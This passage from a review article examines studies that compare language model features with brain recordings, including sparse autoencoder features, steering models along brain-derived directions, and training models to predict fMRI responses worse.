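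The three lines of research are less independent than they sound, because Alexander Huth was an author of two of them and of the dataset. The result is not very surprising if the labels are right. Features labelled "emotions" should be active in emotional passages, and regions known to respond to emotion should respond to those passages. The match is good evidence for the labels, but weaker evidence that the brain and the model represent emotion in the same way.

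Ratings of single words for concreteness, emotion and social content gave a correlation of only 0.31, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that sparse features capture something word ratings miss. The features probably do, since they depend on context. But the comparison was uneven because the ratings didn't cover events or places.

### Two accounts of what drives the fit

Both language studies found that sparse features predict brain responses about as well as raw activations, and that features for people, emotions and places are among the useful ones. Longon and colleagues, by contrast, found that unpacking a vision model's features improved predictions of brain responses, as expected if packing the features together had been hiding a match between the model and the brain.

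They also agree that meaning matters less towards the front of the brain. In Guo and colleagues' data, semantic features alone reached 96% of the score for the full set of sparse features in the posterior temporal region, but 89% in the inferior frontal region.

The two studies seem to disagree about prediction, but they measured different quantities. Lepori and colleagues found surprisal useful throughout the language network and sufficient in one region, while prediction features added little for Guo and colleagues. Those features track how uncertain the model is about the next word, whereas surprisal depends on which word actually comes. After "She put the letter in the", a model's uncertainty would be fairly low, but surprisal would be high if the next word were "fridge". Guo and colleagues controlled for surprisal when predicting reading times but not when predicting brain responses,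 so some of what they attribute to meaning might be processing difficulty.

Lepori and colleagues also needed far fewer features, only about 18 per voxel, while Guo and colleagues used about 6,700 semantic features. A random set of that size, which would include about 2,700 semantic features, scored only 0.198. This suggests that the useful information is spread over many features. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference in feature counts, since six hours of stories can support many more separate weights than two hundred sentences, which are too few to support thousands.

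Guo and colleagues also suggest that a model's middle layers predict the brain best because they have the largest share of semantic features. Both that share and the fit to the brain peak at layer 24. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* similarly attributes the advantage of middle layers to abstract meaning. Dimensionality also peaks in the middle layers, so matching peaks can't show whether meaning or dimensionality explains the fit. Guo and colleagues' controls help more, because random features matched for dimensionality scored only 0.218.

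### From features to shared directions

These results are stronger evidence of shared directions than an ordinary encoding score. The autoencoder fixes each feature's direction before the regression uses any brain data, so the direction labeled "scenery" can't be a mixture fitted to the voxels. If the same feature then predicts voxels with the same sign in eight people, something in their brains varies with that feature.

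But a different autoencoder would give different features. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that features split into finer ones or merge into broader ones as the settings change. One autoencoder might have a single feature for places where another has separate features for rooms and landscapes, and it is unclear which of these the brain is supposed to share. Lepori and colleagues tried a second type of autoencoder, and its features predicted the brain less well. Guo and colleagues got similar results with 8,000 to 32,000 features, but this shows only that the semantic category as a whole is stable, not that any single feature is.

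The language model may also not use a given feature. Critics have questioned whether changing a sparse feature has the expected effect on a model's behaviour. Lepori and colleagues reply that this doesn't affect their work, because they only need interpretable features that predict brain responses. That is reasonable for describing voxels, but a claim that brains and language models share a direction also requires evidence that the language model uses it.

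Lasso adds another problem, because its choice between correlated features is partly arbitrary. Suppose a voxel's response correlates at 0.30 with a feature for places. A second feature, for buildings, correlates at 0.90 with the first and is related to the voxel only through it, so it correlates with the voxel at about 0.27. In a sample of 160 sentences, the buildings feature would show the higher correlation by chance about one time in five. With a dozen related features, one of the wrong ones could easily show the highest correlation.

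Lepori and colleagues checked for this by splitting the sentences into two halves and repeating the selection in each. Across all the abstract and concrete voxels, 11 of the 15 most common features were the same in both halves. For individual voxels, the overlap was much lower, at 0.24 for abstract voxels and 0.19 for concrete ones. If the two lists are equally long, about 39% and 32% of the features on one are also on the other. That is far above chance, given 32,000 possible features, but a new set of sentences would still change most of the features chosen for a given voxel. The most common features across a group of voxels are therefore much more reliable than the list for any one voxel.

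The size of voxels may also explain why general features did best. If each neuron in a voxel responds to only one kind of animal, the voxel as a whole may still respond to all kinds, and a general feature for animals will predict it well. Lepori and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that a set of features could be general and still fail to predict brain responses, so the success of these features is informative. That is true, but it doesn't show that the brain's own features are general.

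Electrodes inside the skull blur brain activity less than fMRI does. *Back to the Feature* used lasso to predict such recordings from sparse features as people listened to a story. Different features predicted activity in the temporal and frontal regions, and the predictive features also differed before and after a word began. The regions had looked alike when raw activations were used as predictors. Lepori and colleagues, by contrast, found that largely the same features predicted activity across regions. fMRI is too slow to detect the differences in timing.

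Both 2026 fMRI studies also took all their features from the language model, so they could not discover a feature that only the brain has. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* tries to remove this limit by learning one set of features from both brain responses and model activations. As *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains, a crosscoder uses separate weights to read from and reconstruct each source, but all the sources share a single set of features. A feature counts as specific to the brain if it helps predict only the brain responses, and as shared if it helps predict the model activations too. But some features may count as shared only because both systems respond to sentence length or rare words, so this method needs the same controls as the others.

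## Changing a language model along directions taken from brain data

A regression can find a direction in a language model's activations that the model never uses. For example, two units in a layer might both increase when a word names something alive, while the next layer takes input only from the first. A regression could predict the property from either unit, but changing the second would not affect what the model writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, calls such information "leftover".

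To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change its activations. The simplest way is steering, which adds a vector to them while the model runs:

h′ = h + av

Steering adds a direction v, multiplied by a strength a, to the list of activations h. If h is (2, 1) and a is 3, steering along (0, 1) gives (2, 4), and the output stays the same because the next layer ignores the second unit. Steering along (1, 0) gives (5, 1), and the model treats the word as more alive.

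### Reading and steering favour different directions

A regression or classifier that reads a property from a model's activations is called a probe. Its weights are a filter, as in the earlier example with the heartbeat, so they partly serve to cancel out other signals. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between the filter and the pattern:

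v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

where d is the difference between the average activations for two classes, such as true and false answers, and Σ holds the variances and covariances within the classes. In the heartbeat example, d is (2, 0) and every entry of Σ is 4, so v is proportional to (4 + λ, −4). A tiny λ gives roughly (1, −1), the filter. With λ = 36, the direction is (1, −0.1), which is close to the pattern.

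An experiment tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers of three language models, using steering strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of the 60 combinations of concept, layer and model, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference in averages than the best directions for reading were.

The researchers also used linear maps to carry directions from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 pairs of models, though nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' criteria. Directions from brain data also reach a language model through a fitted linear map, so they may work better as probes than for steering.

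*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for sparse features. Removing features that both a probe and the model used changed the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

### Axes from magnetic recordings

Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, steered small language models along directions derived from recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories in Chinese. The recordings come from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons. It is much faster than fMRI but less precise about location. The method has five steps:

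1. For each two-second window, measure how steadily the rhythms at pairs of sensors stay in step, and compress the results to 128 numbers.
2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts these numbers from each word's frequency, its part of speech and the change in a GPT model's embedding. Average the predictions for each word.
3. Apply independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into independent ones, to get 20 axes. Label them by comparing them with word lists.
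4. Fit a second ridge regression from a language model's activations to the words' positions on these axes.
5. Steer the language model along the second regression's weights for one axis.

The clearest effect came from steering TinyLlama along a word-frequency axis in a middle layer, which made the model write more common words. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual values. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

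| Direction added | Effect on word frequency | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-derived frequency axis | 0.92 | −0.22 |
| Average of common words minus average of rare words | 1.67 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Probe for frequency, trained on text | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Random direction | −0.02 | Not reported |

Adding a random direction had no effect, so the choice of direction matters. The text probe shifted frequency the wrong way, and Andric takes this as evidence that the brain data contribute something text statistics do not. But the difference in averages, which also comes from text alone, had nearly twice the effect of the brain axis.

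These two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.01. Andric suggests that they affect frequency in different ways. They could also differ because the brain axis is a filter, whereas the difference in averages is a pattern.

Other results were weaker. The frequency axis had no effect in GPT-2 and had the opposite of the intended effect in an earlier layer of TinyLlama. An axis separating function words, such as *the*, from content words had small effects in all three models tested. The animacy axis slightly increased the share of words for living things in TinyLlama's text (d = 0.17). In GPT-2, its effect on the second regression's own score was just short of statistical significance.

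The main problem is the second step, in which Andric averaged predicted brain responses, not measured ones, so every word's entry is a mixture of the three text features. The brain data affect only how the features are mixed, and independent component analysis is designed to undo mixing. It might therefore find much the same axes even if the recordings were shuffled. Repeating all five steps with shuffled recordings would test this, but Andric doesn't report doing so.

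When Andric left frequency out of the features, the correlation with the original frequency axis fell to 0.19, so Andric calls that axis "supervised". The animacy axis is more interesting because animacy was not one of the features. But it hardly changed when Andric rebuilt it from frequency and part of speech alone (the correlation was at least 0.82), so it may mostly reflect part of speech. This could happen if, for example, many of the words labelled animate are people's names.

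### Steering with fMRI responses to logic problems

Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, used fMRI responses from ten people solving 70 logic problems, many with made-up words ("All blons are pink"). They fitted a ridge regression to predict voxel responses from a language model's activations. When the model got a problem wrong and a person got it right, they changed the activations so that the predicted brain response became more similar to that person's measured one. They also included a control with random data in place of brain data.

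Changing a model along directions taken from real fMRI data corrected more wrong answers than using directions taken from random data. The success rate is hard to interpret on its own because there were only two possible answers and the procedure stopped as soon as the model gave the right one. In a better test, changing the models along the average of the successful directions improved four of six models on new problems, while random directions did not help.

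However, people answered by pressing one of two buttons, and the brain regions included one involved in movement. The brain response to a correctly solved problem may therefore include information about the answer. If so, the direction could separate "true" from "false" without reflecting how people reason, and a comparison with random data would not rule this out.

### Training models to predict the brain badly

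Another approach is to remove what a model shares with the brain and see what else it loses. Merlin and Toneva (2026) did this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* with BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model, using fMRI data from people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio programme.

Merlin and Toneva trained each misaligned model to keep predicting words while an added layer learned to predict fMRI responses from its activations. They reversed the corrections that this layer passed back to the rest of the model, so the model learned to make the responses harder to predict. They trained the control models in the same way, but with the fMRI images in shuffled order. They compared a misaligned model with its control only if the misaligned model was significantly worse at predicting fMRI responses and the two did not differ significantly at predicting words.

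They then ran over 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. For each test, they counted a win if one model did significantly better than the other. The misaligned models won significantly less often overall. They also did worse in all five areas of language, but none of these differences was significant when averaged over models and datasets. The overall drop in performance was significant for BERT and Llama on both datasets. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on one dataset (p = 0.055), and the results were inconsistent on the other, where the training had weakened brain prediction significantly in only three of six people.

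The control with shuffled images makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone caused the loss. But the reversed training has nothing consistent to remove when the images are shuffled, whereas with real images it removes any information that predicts brain responses. That information probably includes sentence length and part of speech, both of which the tests cover. The loss may show only that useful information about language also helps predict brain responses. A stronger control would remove an equally predictable signal unrelated to the brain, such as a random mixture of the model's own activations.

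The tests also use probes, so they show that some information became harder to read but don't show that the models became worse at using language. They are therefore limited evidence about the directions the model uses.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain activity better, and these beat the controls in every setting. But the controls still had the reversed training, so the brain data wasn't the only difference between the two groups. The brain-trained models beat the original models in most settings.

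### Sparse features and seven brain networks

In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used fMRI data from four people watching the sitcom *Friends* to change how three models process their input. The models, Qwen3-Omni, Ming-flash-omni-2.0 and MiniCPM-o 4.5, take video, sound and text.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and used ridge regression to predict the responses of 1,000 brain areas, grouped into seven large networks, from its features. To find features specific to each network, they took those whose activity correlated significantly with the network's response and scored each by that correlation minus its median correlation with the other six networks. A feature that correlates at 0.20 with the visual network and typically at 0.05 with the others scores 0.15, while one that correlates at 0.30 with every network scores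 zero. They kept the top 50 entries per network and removed duplicates, which left 185 features for Qwen3-Omni, 184 for Ming and 190 for MiniCPM.

Over the same scenes, the best-matched features in these sets correlated between models at 0.51 to 0.53 on average, against about 0.04 for random sets of other features. This suggests that the models share some features that track brain activity, though these might include simple ones, such as whether anyone is speaking.

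The researchers fed the predicted responses of the seven brain networks back into the models. (For MiniCPM, they predicted these responses from ordinary activations instead of sparse features.) The predicted responses helped set the weights of seven small add-on modules, called experts. The researchers first trained each expert on quiz questions about scenes in which one brain network was unusually active. They then trained the experts on half of each public benchmark and tested them on the rest.

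| Comparison | Average gain in accuracy | Model and benchmark pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained experts against the original model | 6.4 points | 15 |
| Trained experts against random experts | 3.3 points | 15 |
| Real brain signal against a shuffled one, both with trained experts | 0.4 points | 7 |

Trained experts outperformed the original model in all 15 pairs and random experts in 14. But the random experts weren't trained on the quiz questions, so the 3.3-point gain could come from the extra training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training experts on the same questions grouped without brain data. The real brain signal added very little, and most of its average gain came from a single pair.

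They also tested whether the models use brain-aligned features, this time choosing the 24 features most strongly correlated with each brain network. After removing duplicates, they had 98 features for Qwen3-Omni, 111 for Ming and 115 for MiniCPM. They set these features to zero and compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of control features.

In Qwen3-Omni, removing the brain-aligned features cut accuracy on OmniBench from 61% to 52%, while removing the control features left it at 61%. In the other two models, removing the brain-aligned features did almost no more damage than removing the controls. Of the 67 additional errors Qwen3-Omni made across five benchmarks, 52 were on OmniBench. The control features also had less activation, so removing them was a smaller change. The result suggests that Qwen3-Omni relies on some features that predict brain responses, at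 least for some tasks.

### How close does a direction have to be?

A brain-derived direction can steer a model even if it doesn't match the direction the model uses. If the cosine between the two is 0.2 and the steering strength is 5, steering moves the activations by 1 along the model's own direction and by 4.9 at right angles to it. The smaller component may be enough to change the text as intended. Successful steering is therefore evidence of a usable correspondence between the brain data and the model, but only weak evidence that the two directions match.

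For animacy, a stricter test would convert the brain-derived filter into a pattern before adding it to the model. Adding the pattern should make the model more likely to treat a lamppost as something that grows or dies, but not more likely to describe it as having fur or a face. The pattern should do this better than directions made from shuffled brain data, and about as well as the model's own animacy direction at the same strength.

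Even that would test only the model. The brain's direction might be information that a scanner can detect but the rest of the brain doesn't use. Researchers can choose sentences that they expect to increase activity along it, but a new sentence changes many other things in the brain too. To show that people use the direction, researchers would have to change brain activity along it while keeping the sentence the same, and check whether people's judgments about what is alive also changed.
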